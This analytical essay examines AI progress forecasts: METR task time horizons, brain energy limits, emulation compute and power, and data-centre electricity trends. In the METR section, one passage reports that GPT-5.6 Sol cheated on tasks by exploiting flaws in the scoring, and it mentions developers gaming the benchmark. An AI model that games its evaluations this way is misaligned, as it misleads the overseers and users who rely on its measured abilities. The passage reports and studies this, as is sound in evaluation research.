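With the new tasks, progress since 2023 looked about 20% faster, mostly because METR had re-measured many of the same models. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, partly because METR kept its old estimates for models released before 2023.

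In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from following the data too closely. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. A 20% cut delays every later milestone by about a third of a doubling time (log2(1/0.8)), which is one month at the fastest rate in the table and two months at the slowest.

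### When the horizon would reach a month

Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the trend to tasks that take 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. They chose a month partly because new employees often start to be useful after about that long. Their central estimate for when AI would reach that task length was mid-2029, or as early as 2027 if the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 continued.

The same calculation can start from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes in November 2025. A working month is 167 × 60 = 10,020 minutes, so the number of doublings needed is

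log2(10,020 / 320) = 4.97.

At 89 days per doubling, five doublings take about 440 days and end in February 2027. At 131 days they end in September 2027, and at 196 days in July 2028. The table shows the intermediate horizons each rate implies.

| Date | Doubling every 196 days | Every 131 days | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 7 hours | 8 hours | 9 hours |
| November 2026 | 19 hours | 37 hours | 93 hours |
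| February 2027 | 25 hours | 55 hours | 167 hours |

The Opus 4.6 measurement is consistent with all three forecasts, because its interval of 5 to 66 hours contains their values for February 2026. For February 2027, the slowest forecast (196 days) is 25 hours and the fastest (89 days) is 167 hours, almost seven times as long. If the best model's whole interval is below 167 hours then, the 89-day forecast was too fast. If the whole interval is well above 25 hours, the 196-day forecast was too slow. If no model has reached 167 hours by the summer of 2028, the 196-day forecast was too fast.

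Such a test needs a precise measurement. The top of Opus 4.5's interval is about four times the bottom, so the interval is narrow enough to exclude at least one of the two extreme forecasts. The top of Opus 4.6's interval is 13 times the bottom, so that interval could include both.

### Why the test is failing at the top

To find the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 50%, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the test, which left few tasks that could set an upper limit on its ability. In a progress report for February 2026, METR described Time Horizon 1.1 as nearly saturated.

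METR also excludes models with horizons above 16 hours when it fits its trend. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, follows the same rule when it extrapolates to a working month. The 89-day forecast passes 16 hours in April 2026 and the 196-day forecast in October, so the two differ mostly in the range where METR doesn't trust its measurements. Excluding the strongest models could also hide an acceleration.

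Another weak point is that METR had human timings for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the rest. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that METR also had only 14 tasks lasting between one and four hours, the range that decided most of the results in 2025. The topics of these tasks were public, so a developer could raise its score by training on similar problems, even unintentionally. In a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the paper's authors explained that the team had made about as few tasks as it could while keeping the error bars acceptable.

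Month-long tasks would cost far more. Suppose METR wanted three successful human timings for each of 30 such tasks, and people again succeeded about half the time. If failed attempts took as long as successful ones, the timings would need

30 × 3 × 2 × 167 ≈ 30,000 hours,

twelve times as much human work as the original study.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised a different problem in June 2026, which was cheating, or getting a task marked as done by illegitimate means such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring. METR detected more cheating by it than by any other public model tested with the same software. R&D World reports the three results METR got by treating those attempts in different ways. The last column below shows how fast the horizon would have doubled under each result in the seven months since Opus 4.5.

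| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 198 days |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) | 57 days |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | under 38 days |

So the same model can fit the slowest trend or exceed the fastest, depending on the scoring rule. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure is the best-justified rule for judging what users can rely on, but it may understate what the model could do without cheating.

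METR published its next large update on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new evidence on public models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially. The lengths of the new tasks are again partly estimates, so adding longer tasks doesn't by itself solve the problem of human timings.

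### Reliability and the choice of people

A program that works half the time is often useless, so the 50% horizon can overstate what AI can take over. Kwa and colleagues reply that the choice of 50% barely affects the trend, since the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207. A stricter standard mainly delays the forecast dates. If the 80% horizon is five times shorter, it reaches a working month 2.3 doublings later, in about September 2027 at 89 days per doubling or October 2029 at 196.

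That reply works for an 80% success rate but not for the higher reliability many jobs need. With β at 0.86, the 99% horizon is about 200 times shorter than the 50% horizon, whereas with a constant failure rate it would be about 70 times shorter. Kwa and colleagues had too little data to measure even a 95% horizon with confidence.

The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, objects to using human time to measure difficulty at all. For some tasks, human time is a poor guide to how hard they are for AI. Ord mentions simple spatial reasoning, which is quick for people but hard for AI, and other tasks would take people extremely long but AI very little time. Within METR's tasks, though, human time predicts difficulty well, accounting for about 80% of the variation in models' average success.

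A model's measured time horizon depends on whose times are used. When METR tested a small set of real repairs to its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The AI's success matched what the contractors' times predicted but was worse than the maintainers' times predicted. The same model could therefore have a horizon of one hour measured against one group and ten hours against another. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* also criticizes METR's human sample as small and biased.

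If the sample distorts all the lengths by the same factor, the doubling time stays the same and only the dates move. A tenfold error is 3.3 doublings, which shifts them by just under ten months at the fastest rate and 21 months at the slowest. But an error that varies with task length also changes the doubling time. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, they got a doubling time of about 70 days. They suspect its annotators underestimated how long the easy tasks take, which would have made the older models look weaker and progress look faster.

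### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear goals. Few penalise mistakes, and none requires the AI to work with anyone else. Lee contrasts these tasks with ordinary workplaces, where it may be unclear what needs doing and people can disagree about whether a finished job is good. Automatic scoring probably also favours AI, because developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a computer can check the answer.

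Kwa and colleagues looked for this effect by scoring their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the environment changes while the model is working. At a given task length, models did worse on messier tasks, but they improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones. This is useful evidence that progress is not confined to the tidiest problems, but it is limited evidence about real jobs because even the messiest tasks were scored automatically.

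The November 2026 update tested judgement more directly. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed these more creative tests, wasn't surprised by the results.

AI companies have begun to publish data on their own work. In November 2026, the technology writer Ramez Naam used figures from OpenAI and Google in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to estimate 80% horizons on real research tasks, and got about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he corrected for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the tools the AI used.

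METR's chart gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026, an 80% horizon of four hours. For newer models, Naam extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The resulting horizons work out to about nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times its real-work figure, and about six hours for Google, 41 times its real-work figure.

Much of that gap might come from whose time is measured. If OpenAI measures task length by how long its own researchers take, it is timing people who resemble METR's maintainers more than METR's contractors. Dividing the 33-fold gap by METR's factor of 5 to 18 leaves a gap of 1.8 to 6.6 times. Naam puts the difference between the two groups at tenfold at most and attributes the rest of the gap to the messiness of real work. METR's range comes from too few repairs to show how much of the gap this difference explains.

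Naam's stronger evidence is his report that OpenAI's real-work horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. Differences in who does the timing can't easily explain this, because they would lower the whole trend line without flattening it. A change in the tasks might explain it. METR gives every model the same problems, whereas researchers may give better models harder work, so the measured success rate could stay flat while the models improve. OpenAI could test this by running its successive models on one fixed sample of real tasks. Until someone runs that test, a METR horizon of a month shouldn't count as evidence that AI can do a month of a researcher's job.

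### Whether the trend will continue

The method does not guarantee that an exponential trend will continue. Kwa and colleagues expected that training models to act on their own, and later the automation of AI research, could speed the trend up, and that limits on computing could slow it down. Most of their uncertainty about the date came from possible changes in the trend and from the difference between benchmark tasks and real ones, but their calculated intervals include neither.

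*Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, on the blog Second Thoughts, argued that the original study provided little evidence about AGI and weakened the case for the most aggressive forecasts. That was reasonable when the headline doubling time was seven months, but growth has since been faster. METR's January 2026 note estimated that task length increased about sixfold in the nine months after the study appeared, doubling every three and a half months.

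A METR study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, suggests one reason a trend might steepen. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's own index of benchmark results had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's research and was confident that faster growth in computing was not the cause. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of the acceleration.

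Anthropic's evidence is hard to weigh because the company removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR also warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. It saw no sign of a major obstacle to progress over the following 12 months but had little confidence in that conclusion.

### Turning a horizon into a date

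The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses time horizons to estimate when AI could take over the programming involved in AI research. This is another use of the intersection method. It requires guessing the horizon such an AI would need, counting the doublings to reach it from today's best model, and estimating how long each doubling will take. Witkin reports that the group considers METR's test the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

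The doublings need not all take the same time. In another passage of its January note, METR accepts that there is a good argument for growth that eventually becomes faster than exponential. An AGI could complete tasks of any length, so its time horizon would be infinite, and a steady exponential never reaches infinity. If today's doubling takes d days and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, n doublings take

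d × (1 − r^n) / (1 − r) days.

When r is less than one, even infinitely many doublings finish in d / (1 − r) days.

The next table applies this calculation to Opus 4.5's 320-minute horizon, counting a working year as 2,000 hours. It leaves out any further speed-up from AI that helps with research. The required horizons are illustrations, not the AI Futures Project's own estimates.

| Required 50% horizon | Doublings | 196 days each | 131 days each | 89 days each | 131 days at first, each 10% shorter |
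|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 working month | 5.0 | mid-2028 | late 2027 | early 2027 | mid-2027 |
| 1 working year | 8.6 | mid-2030 | late 2028 | late 2027 | early 2028 |
| 10 working years | 11.9 | early 2032 | early 2030 | late 2028 | mid-2028 |
| 100 working years | 15.2 | early 2034 | mid-2031 | mid-2029 | late 2028 |
| Infinite | no limit | never | never | never | mid-2029 |

With steady growth, the forecast date depends heavily on the required horizon. At 131 days per doubling, reaching a horizon of 100 working years takes five and a half years, more than three and a half of them after the horizon passes one month. Each tenfold increase in the requirement adds 14 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the requirement matters much less, because the horizon grows from one month to infinity in about two years.

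The requirement is also hard to state clearly. METR asks whether a model with a three-year horizon should be able to do a person's three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or with no help at all. It concludes that there is no right answer, because its tasks involve no back-and-forth with people. *AI 2027* used a METR-style scale for its fast scenario. By Naam's account, the scenario had AI completing months-long human tasks by late 2026 and tasks that take people more than a year by the end of 2027.

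METR describes the AI Futures Project's model as highly sensitive to exactly how growth speeds up, and says there is little data on this. If each doubling is 5% shorter than the last, the table's horizon becomes infinite in early 2033. If each is 15% shorter, it becomes infinite in spring 2028. The measurements so far can't distinguish between such values, because over three doublings, making each one 10% shorter than the last removes only 38 days out of 392, far less than the uncertainty in any one model's horizon.

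## Power and energy budgets

Forecasters use energy figures to set an upper limit on how much computation a brain could be doing, to estimate the cost of running an emulation, and to check whether companies are building the hardware that AI timelines assume. A watt is one joule per second. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, a large power station produces roughly a gigawatt (10^9 watts), and the world generates an average of about 3.5 terawatts (3.5 × 10^12 watts) of electricity.

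### Counting the signals a brain can afford

Merkle's estimate of the brain's speed comes from the energy it takes to move a nerve signal. Many nerve fibres have an insulating sheath with a gap about every millimetre, and the signal jumps from gap to gap. Each jump discharges a small piece of membrane that stores charge like a capacitor, and the cell then has to recharge it. Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, put the capacitance C at 9 × 10^-13 farads and the voltage V at 0.11 volts, so each jump costs

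½ × C × V² = ½ × 9 × 10^-13 × 0.11² ≈ 5 × 10^-15 joules.

He took the brain's total power as 25 watts and allowed 10 watts for useful computation, which gives

10 / (5 × 10^-15) = 2 × 10^15 jumps per second.

To convert jumps into synaptic operations, Merkle needed the average distance between synapses, which the textbooks didn't give. He reasoned that people recognise an image in about 100 milliseconds, enough time for a signal to cross at most 100 synapses in a row. In that time the signal travels about 100 millimetres, from the eye to slightly beyond the back of the brain. This gives one synapse per millimetre, so one jump corresponds to one synaptic operation.

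Merkle's final range of 10^13 to 10^16 operations per second also reflects two other estimates. He got 10^16 by multiplying 10^15 synapses by ten signals a second, and 10^12 to 10^14 by scaling up from the retina.

The weakest step is the distance between synapses, which applies a figure from one long visual pathway to the whole brain. A fibre inside the cortex can form many synapses in a millimetre, which would make the true number of synaptic operations higher. The 10 watts is probably too generous, which would make the true number lower. *Energetics of the brain and AI* (Sandberg, 2016) cites an audit by Lennie in which spikes use about 13% of the brain's energy and keeping resting cells charged uses 38%. At 13% of 20 watts, the brain could power only 5 × 10^14 jumps.

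Sandberg also describes a calculation by the physicist Karlheinz Meier, who divided the 20 watts equally between 10^11 spikes and 10^15 synaptic transmissions a second. Meier's total is close to Merkle's, but he assumed the firing rate instead of deriving it from the energy.

An energy audit can put an upper bound on how many signals the brain sends per second, but converting that bound to FLOP/s also requires the number of FLOPs per signal, which is disputed.

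### What Landauer's principle rules out

Landauer's principle sets a minimum of about 3 × 10^-21 joules per erased bit at body temperature, so the brain's 20 watts allows at most about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. Sandberg's report gives the energy as 1.3 × 10^-21 joules, which makes his limit on erasures more than twice as high as it should be. Landauer derived the formula for a simple case, as the physicist David Wolpert pointed out in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020).

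Erasing a bit is not the same as performing a FLOP, and nothing suggests that the brain operates near the Landauer limit. Sandberg cites a simple model by Monteforte and Wolf in which a network of neurons loses about one bit of information per spike. At 10^11 spikes a second, the brain would lose 10^11 bits a second, which requires at least 3 × 10^-10 watts. The real brain uses about 70 billion times as much power.

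The limit is more informative about computers that imitate brains. An emulation that applies the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, a detailed model of a neuron's membrane, separately at each synapse would need about 10^21 FLOP/s, assuming 10^11 neurons, 8,000 synapses per neuron and 1.2 million FLOP/s per synapse. According to *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023), an operation on N-bit numbers erases at least about N bits. With 16-bit numbers, the emulation would erase 1.5 × 10^22 bits a second and use at least 46 watts at body temperature, so no conventional computer at that temperature could run this model on the brain's 20 watts.

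Sandberg concludes that synapses are fairly efficient, but says a model that needs less computation might do the same job. Eugene Izhikevich's neuron model takes 13 FLOP per simulated millisecond, compared with 1,200 for the Hodgkin-Huxley model.

### The electricity bill for an emulation

Nvidia's H100, a chip that AI companies bought in huge numbers in 2023 and 2024, performs about 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers and draws up to 700 watts. That is 7 × 10^-13 joules per FLOP, so

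power in watts = FLOP/s × 7 × 10^-13.

The table applies this to Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s for matching the brain's abilities, and to three requirements for emulating a brain in increasing biological detail. The last column assumes electricity costs $50 per megawatt-hour.

| FLOP/s | H100 chips | Power | Multiple of a brain's 20 watts | Electricity per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 1 | 700 watts | 35 | $300 |
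| 10^19 | 10,000 | 7 megawatts | 350,000 | $3 million |
| 10^22 | 10 million | 7 gigawatts | 350 million | $3 billion |
| 10^25 | 10 billion | 7 terawatts | 350 billion | $3 trillion |

A brain emulation would use about as much electricity as a small factory at the lowest level of detail and twice the world's electricity at the highest. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018) gives a similarly wide range, 10 to 10^11 watts, for the power needed to simulate a human brain. Sandberg remarks that people can arrive at any energy requirement they want by choosing how many operations per second to assume.

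The table also shows why it's misleading to give a single figure for how many times more efficient the brain is than a computer. The figure depends mostly on the disputed estimate of how much compute the brain's work takes. It is 35 if that work takes 10^15 FLOP/s and 350 million if it takes 10^22.

Real machines would need more power than the table shows. Chips need servers, network equipment and cooling, and Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated that the 16,000 H100s used to train LLaMa-3.1-405B needed 27 megawatts, or about 1,700 watts per chip. They also achieved only about 40% of their rated speed. Together these multiply the power by

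(1,700 / 700) / 0.4 ≈ 6,

so the least detailed emulation would need about 42 megawatts instead of seven.

Moving data could add far more. An H100 reads about 3.35 × 10^12 bytes a second from its main memory. If it performs only one operation on each two-byte number it reads, it performs 1.7 × 10^12 operations a second, about 1/600 of its rated speed. Training a language model avoids this by using each number many times before fetching the next. A brain emulation may be less able to do this, because each synapse has its own strength, which the emulation uses only when a spike arrives. A chip waiting for data draws less power than a busy one, but nowhere near 600 times less, so each operation takes more energy. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) lists memory capacity and the speed of connections between chips as the main hardware bottlenecks for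 simulating mammalian brains, ahead of processing power.

A project could reduce its power demand by running the emulation slowly. At a thousandth of normal speed, the 10^22 FLOP/s emulation needs only 7 megawatts, but it takes almost 17 minutes to simulate one second. That second still uses 7 × 10^9 joules, or about $100 of electricity.

### How quickly chips become more efficient

The physicist Lawrence Krauss used a similar calculation in 2015 to argue that thinking computers were far away. He estimated that a computer with a human mind's storage and processing power would need more than 10 terawatts, 10^12 times the 10 watts he assumed a brain uses. Closing that gap takes about 40 doublings in efficiency. He assumed three years per doubling and got 120 years.

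Sandberg replied that energy per operation had been halving every 1.57 years, a trend called Koomey's law. That reduces Krauss's wait to 63 years. Sandberg also worked out that Krauss must have assumed the brain performs 4 × 10^20 operations a second, which is more than most estimates. That is how many operations 10 terawatts could power at 25 nanojoules each, Sandberg's average for all the computers then in use. On H100s the same number of operations would take 280 megawatts, about 1/36,000 of Krauss's figure. Much of that reduction comes from using an efficient chip instead of an average computer, and Krauss could have based his estimate on an efficient chip in 2015.

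Sandberg gives the Titan X, a 2015 graphics card, as an example of good efficiency at about 4 × 10^-11 joules per FLOP. From that card to the H100 of 2022, efficiency doubled about every 3.6 years, based on the H100's 32-bit speed without its specialised matrix circuits. Using the H100's 16-bit speed instead gives a doubling every 1.2 years. Both rates are defensible, so, as with Kurzweil's prices, a forecaster has to choose a number format before anyone can score the trend.

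Chips are still far from the physical limits on energy efficiency. At room temperature, the minimum energy to erase 16 bits is 4.6 × 10^-20 joules, and an H100 uses 15 million times that per FLOP. If efficiency improved at Koomey's original rate, chips would reach that minimum in about 37 years, or around 2060.

Sandberg built this trend into his 2014 model of when emulation might arrive. He fitted S-shaped curves to past data on energy efficiency and combined them with his scenarios for computing power. Most of the resulting emulations needed much more power than a brain, and some needed more than the world's electricity production. Those that needed the most power tended to be early ones delayed by hardware. When neuroscience was the last obstacle, chips had improved for many more years, and the emulations could run on very little power.

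After 2050, more and more of Sandberg's efficiency curves approach or cross the Landauer limit. To go below that limit, engineers would need reversible computing, which avoids erasing information. Cooling a computer from 300 kelvin to 3 would lower the limit a hundredfold, but refrigeration takes energy, so the net gain would be modest. Sandberg's median date for emulation is 2064, so some of the low-power emulations in his later scenarios probably depend on technology that nobody has built at scale.

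Two simplifications weaken these results. Sandberg sampled the hardware and energy curves independently, although progress in one usually brings progress in the other. He also left out the price of electricity. Powering a 7-gigawatt emulation for four months would use up his largest project budget, a billion dollars. Including electricity costs would delay some of the early arrival dates in his results.

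### A claimed energy limit on superintelligence

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, argue that energy makes superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, highly unlikely on current kinds of computer. Their equation is

E = E_brain × f × G × s.

E_brain is the power a brain uses, which they estimate at 12 watts. f is how many times less efficient computers are than brains, G is the number of human brains the AI has to match, and s is how far it has to exceed them.

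They derive f from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in great biological detail. Simulating one second in 10 million neurons took eight hours at 270 kilowatts. Scaling up to the 10^11 neurons of a human brain gives 2.7 gigawatts, still running about 30,000 times too slowly. They put f at 2.7 × 10^13 after correcting for the speed. They set s at 3, because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and G at the world's population of 8 billion:

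12 × 2.7 × 10^13 × 8 × 10^9 × 3 ≈ 7.8 × 10^24 watts.

This is about 2% of the Sun's total output. Matching even one person would take 9.7 × 10^14 watts, about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States.

Stiefel and Coggan divide 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts and get 9 × 10^8 instead of 2.25 × 10^8, so their totals are about four times too high. This error is small compared with the uncertainty in the other inputs. In their preprint, *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, they used 8 million people, reasoning that 1% of humanity spends a tenth of its time planning and coordinating. The published version counts everyone, which multiplies the answer by a thousand without any new measurement. The preprint also used a slowdown ten times too large, so the total rose only a hundredfold between versions.

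The next table keeps s at 3 and changes the other assumptions.

| Assumptions | Power |
|---|---|
| Published, matching 8 billion people | 7.8 × 10^24 watts |
| Published, matching one person | 9.7 × 10^14 watts |
| One person, arithmetic corrected | 2.3 × 10^14 watts |
| One person, the same simulation at an H100's rated efficiency | 9 × 10^11 watts |
| One person, 10^15 FLOP/s on an H100 | 2,100 watts |

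Using newer chips lowers the power estimate by a factor of about 260, but only to three-quarters of US generating capacity. This assumes that Blue Brain's software would run at an H100's full 16-bit speed, which it might not. Stiefel and Coggan are therefore right that a very detailed emulation would need an enormous amount of power on present hardware. They also point out that the Blue Brain simulation omits many processes inside cells, so a more faithful model would need more power.

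The drop to 2,100 watts comes from no longer requiring the machine to copy the brain's biology. Stiefel and Coggan agree that an AI needn't copy the brain's structure, but they insist that it must carry out the same amount of computation. They compare this to pulling a cart, which takes the same work whether a car or an ox does it. The comparison fails because the cart's weight and the road fix a minimum amount of work, whereas the only known minimum for reaching a correct answer is Landauer's limit, which is tiny.

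Sandberg argued in 2016 that people and machines needn't use similar amounts of energy on the same task. Sorting a list of a thousand items takes a person about an hour, in which a 20-watt brain uses 72,000 joules. A 150-watt laptop processor that finishes in a millisecond uses 0.15 joules. The brain can't use its low-level circuits directly for sorting, so it has to rely on slow, general-purpose thought. The example shows that the brain's energy use isn't a lower limit on what a task requires, although sorting is an unusually favourable case for computers.

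Language models give a less one-sided comparison. LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models in the Turing test trials, fits in the memory of about ten H100s, which together draw at most 7 kilowatts. Stiefel and Coggan don't count written text as proof of human-level intelligence, and they rule out "shortcuts" through clever programs by assumption. That makes their claim hard to test, because any efficient machine can be dismissed as not truly intelligent. It would be fairer to choose a set of tasks beforehand and count the claimed limit as wrong if a machine beat people at all of them on less than a gigawatt.

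### The internet and the power stations of 1999

AI timelines also depend on electricity because companies need it for their largest training runs. Power stations and data centres are hard to hide and take years to build, so outsiders can check this part of a forecast early. But power forecasts can be badly wrong, as one was during an earlier computing boom.

In 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that the internet already used about 8% of US electricity and that the digital economy could use half of it within a decade. Koomey and his colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory checked the 8% figure and found it too high by a factor of at least eight. Among other things, Huber and Mills had assumed that a typical personal computer and its accessories drew about 1,000 watts, several times the actual figure.

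Correcting an eightfold overestimate of the starting level adds three doublings to the wait, at any growth rate. Usage that starts at 1% has to double 5.6 times to reach 50%, compared with 2.6 times if it starts at 8%. Huber and Mills also underestimated how much more efficient the equipment would become.

Lovins (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, recalls the coal industry's version of the claim, that information technology would use half the country's electricity by 2020. Data centres used only about 4.5% in 2024. That figure excludes home and office computers, but they could not make up the difference. Lovins, a longtime advocate of energy efficiency, says that such claims led companies to build hundreds of unneeded power plants. Deregulation of electricity markets probably contributed too.

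### Forecasts of AI's power use

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most specific recent forecast in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He expected the power use of the largest training cluster to grow tenfold every two years.

| Year | Aschenbrenner's largest cluster | Largest site in operation |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100 megawatts | xAI's Colossus, roughly 150 megawatts |
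| 2026 | 1 gigawatt | xAI's Colossus 2, about 946 megawatts |
| 2028 | 10 gigawatts | |
| 2030 | 100 gigawatts | |

The 2024 figure barely counts as a forecast, because companies were already building clusters of that size. The 2026 figure was a real forecast, and it came within about 6% of Epoch AI's September 2026 estimate for Colossus 2. The match is slightly looser than that percentage suggests, because Aschenbrenner was forecasting a training cluster, whereas Epoch AI estimated the capacity of a whole site, which can also run models for customers.

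Power can be converted into training computation. At 1,700 watts for each 10^15 FLOP/s and 40% of rated speed, 946 megawatts running for 100 days gives

(946 × 10^6 / 1,700) × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 2 × 10^27 FLOP.

That is about 50 times the computation used to train LLaMa-3.1-405B. Newer chips do more per watt than the H100, so the true figure should be higher.

Accurate forecasts of power, like the hardware forecasts of the 1990s, are only weak evidence for claims about capability, such as Aschenbrenner's claim that AGI by 2027 was plausible.

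Epoch AI's 2024 forecast for 2030 was more cautious. Epoch expected a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP to need about 6 gigawatts, roughly 200 times the power used to train LLaMa-3.1-405B, for 5,000 times the computation. Power would grow less than computation because of more efficient chips, shorter number formats and longer training runs. Epoch estimated that single sites could supply 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, and that companies could get more by spreading a run over several sites.

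Forecasts of total electricity use are harder to score, partly because their definitions differ. In January 2024, the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that data centres and cryptocurrency together would use between 620 and 1,050 terawatt-hours in 2026. In April 2025, it estimated that data centres alone used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 and projected that they would use 945 in 2030, or growth of 15% a year. At that rate, they would use about 550 in 2026. Cryptocurrency would have to use nearly as much again for the total to reach 1,050, so that figure was almost certainly too high. The bottom of the range remains plausible, but complete figures for 2026 don't exist yet.

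Other forecasters expect much faster growth than the IEA. Lovins cites a projection by the consultancy McKinsey that worldwide data-centre load would rise 441% between 2023 and 2030, to about 5.4 times its starting level. The IEA's figures imply that data centres' electricity use will be about 2.6 times its 2023 level by 2030. McKinsey projects load and the IEA projects yearly consumption, but that alone is unlikely to explain a twofold difference.

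National and global totals for electricity use are also a poor test of AI timelines. Lovins puts the average power of all the world's data centres in 2023 at about 41 gigawatts, of which AI used 3.3. A one-gigawatt training site would add about 30% to AI's 2023 power use, but only about 0.03% to world electricity use. Lovins is right that AI had barely affected US electricity demand by 2024, but this is consistent with training clusters growing as fast as Aschenbrenner expected.

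Announced projects are an even worse guide. By early 2025, developers had contracts for 40 gigawatts of new data centres in northern Virginia, about eight times the existing load. The Texas grid operator had requests for 99 gigawatts of new supply, including 41 for data centres, although the grid's record peak was 85.5 gigawatts. Lovins expects developers will never build many of these projects. A fair score should count the power a site is using, or at least the equipment that satellite photographs show in place.

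It should be possible to tell the forecasts apart by the end of 2028. The largest site has to grow about 2.9x a year from 946 megawatts in September 2026 to reach Aschenbrenner's 10 gigawatts by then, but only 1.5x a year to reach Epoch AI's 6 gigawatts by the end of 2030. Some evidence should arrive sooner. Lovins reported in May 2025 that gas turbine makers had sold out for more than six years, so anyone planning a 10-gigawatt site for 2028 must already have turbines on order or another source of power. If no such site is visibly under construction by late 2027, Aschenbrenner's forecast will almost certainly fail.

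## How much computing an uploaded brain would need

The computing an emulation needs depends on how much of the brain's mechanism it has to copy, and nobody knows how much that is. In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom therefore estimated the requirement at several levels of biological detail, then used price trends to project a date for each level. People still quote these estimates, but some contain mistakes. Most of these errors shift a date by a few years, and one inflates a memory figure by a factor of a hundred billion.

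### The levels of detail

The roadmap has eleven levels. The first two treat the brain as a set of information-processing modules or connected regions, and the last includes quantum effects. Sandberg and Bostrom gave no total computing requirement for those three. For the others they multiplied three numbers:

things to track × FLOP per update × updates per second = FLOP/s.

The years in the table are when they expected $1 million to buy enough speed to run the model in real time. They used one price trend for ordinary computers and a faster one for supercomputers.

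| Level | What the model tracks | FLOP/s | Memory, terabytes | Ordinary computers | Super-computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Populations | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 50 | 2023 | 2008 |
| 4. Spiking network | Each neuron's spikes and each synapse's state | 10^18 | 8,000 | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Voltages, currents and ions in each part of a neuron | 10^22 | 10,000 | 2068 | 2033 |
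| 6. Metabolome | Also neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10^25 | 10^6 | 2087 | 2044 |
| 7. Proteome | Also proteins and gene activity | 10^26 | 10^7 | 2093 | 2048 |
| 8. Protein complexes | Also the states those complexes are in | 10^27 | 10^8 | 2100 | 2052 |
| 9. Distribution | Also where in the cell the complexes are | 10^30 | 10^9 | 2119 | 2063 |
| 10. Single molecules | The position and velocity of every molecule | 10^43 | 3 × 10^14 | 2201 | 2111 |

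More detailed models need more computing but less understanding of how the brain works. The mechanics of a molecule are well understood, whereas a model built from brain regions would need a theory of what each region computes. In principle, a project with unlimited computing could reproduce the brain's behaviour by simulating its molecules, without anyone knowing how they produce that behaviour.

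The forecast assumes that an emulation can model the brain at a much coarser level than molecules. This requires scale separation, meaning that the large-scale behaviour of a system doesn't depend on the details of its smallest parts. Lasers have this property, so engineers can predict a laser's beam without following every atom, but turbulent fluids don't, because small eddies keep affecting large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if the brain lacks scale separation.

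When polled, most experts at the 2007 workshop expected the cut-off to be between levels 4 and 6. Two were more optimistic, and two thought that elements of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary at first. Even the majority's range covers seven orders of magnitude in FLOP/s, which puts the earliest and latest dates 25 years apart on the supercomputer trend and 45 years apart on the other.

The first emulation may also need more detail than later ones, because its builders won't yet know what they can safely leave out. A forecast of the first success should therefore give extra weight to the levels of detail that need more computing.

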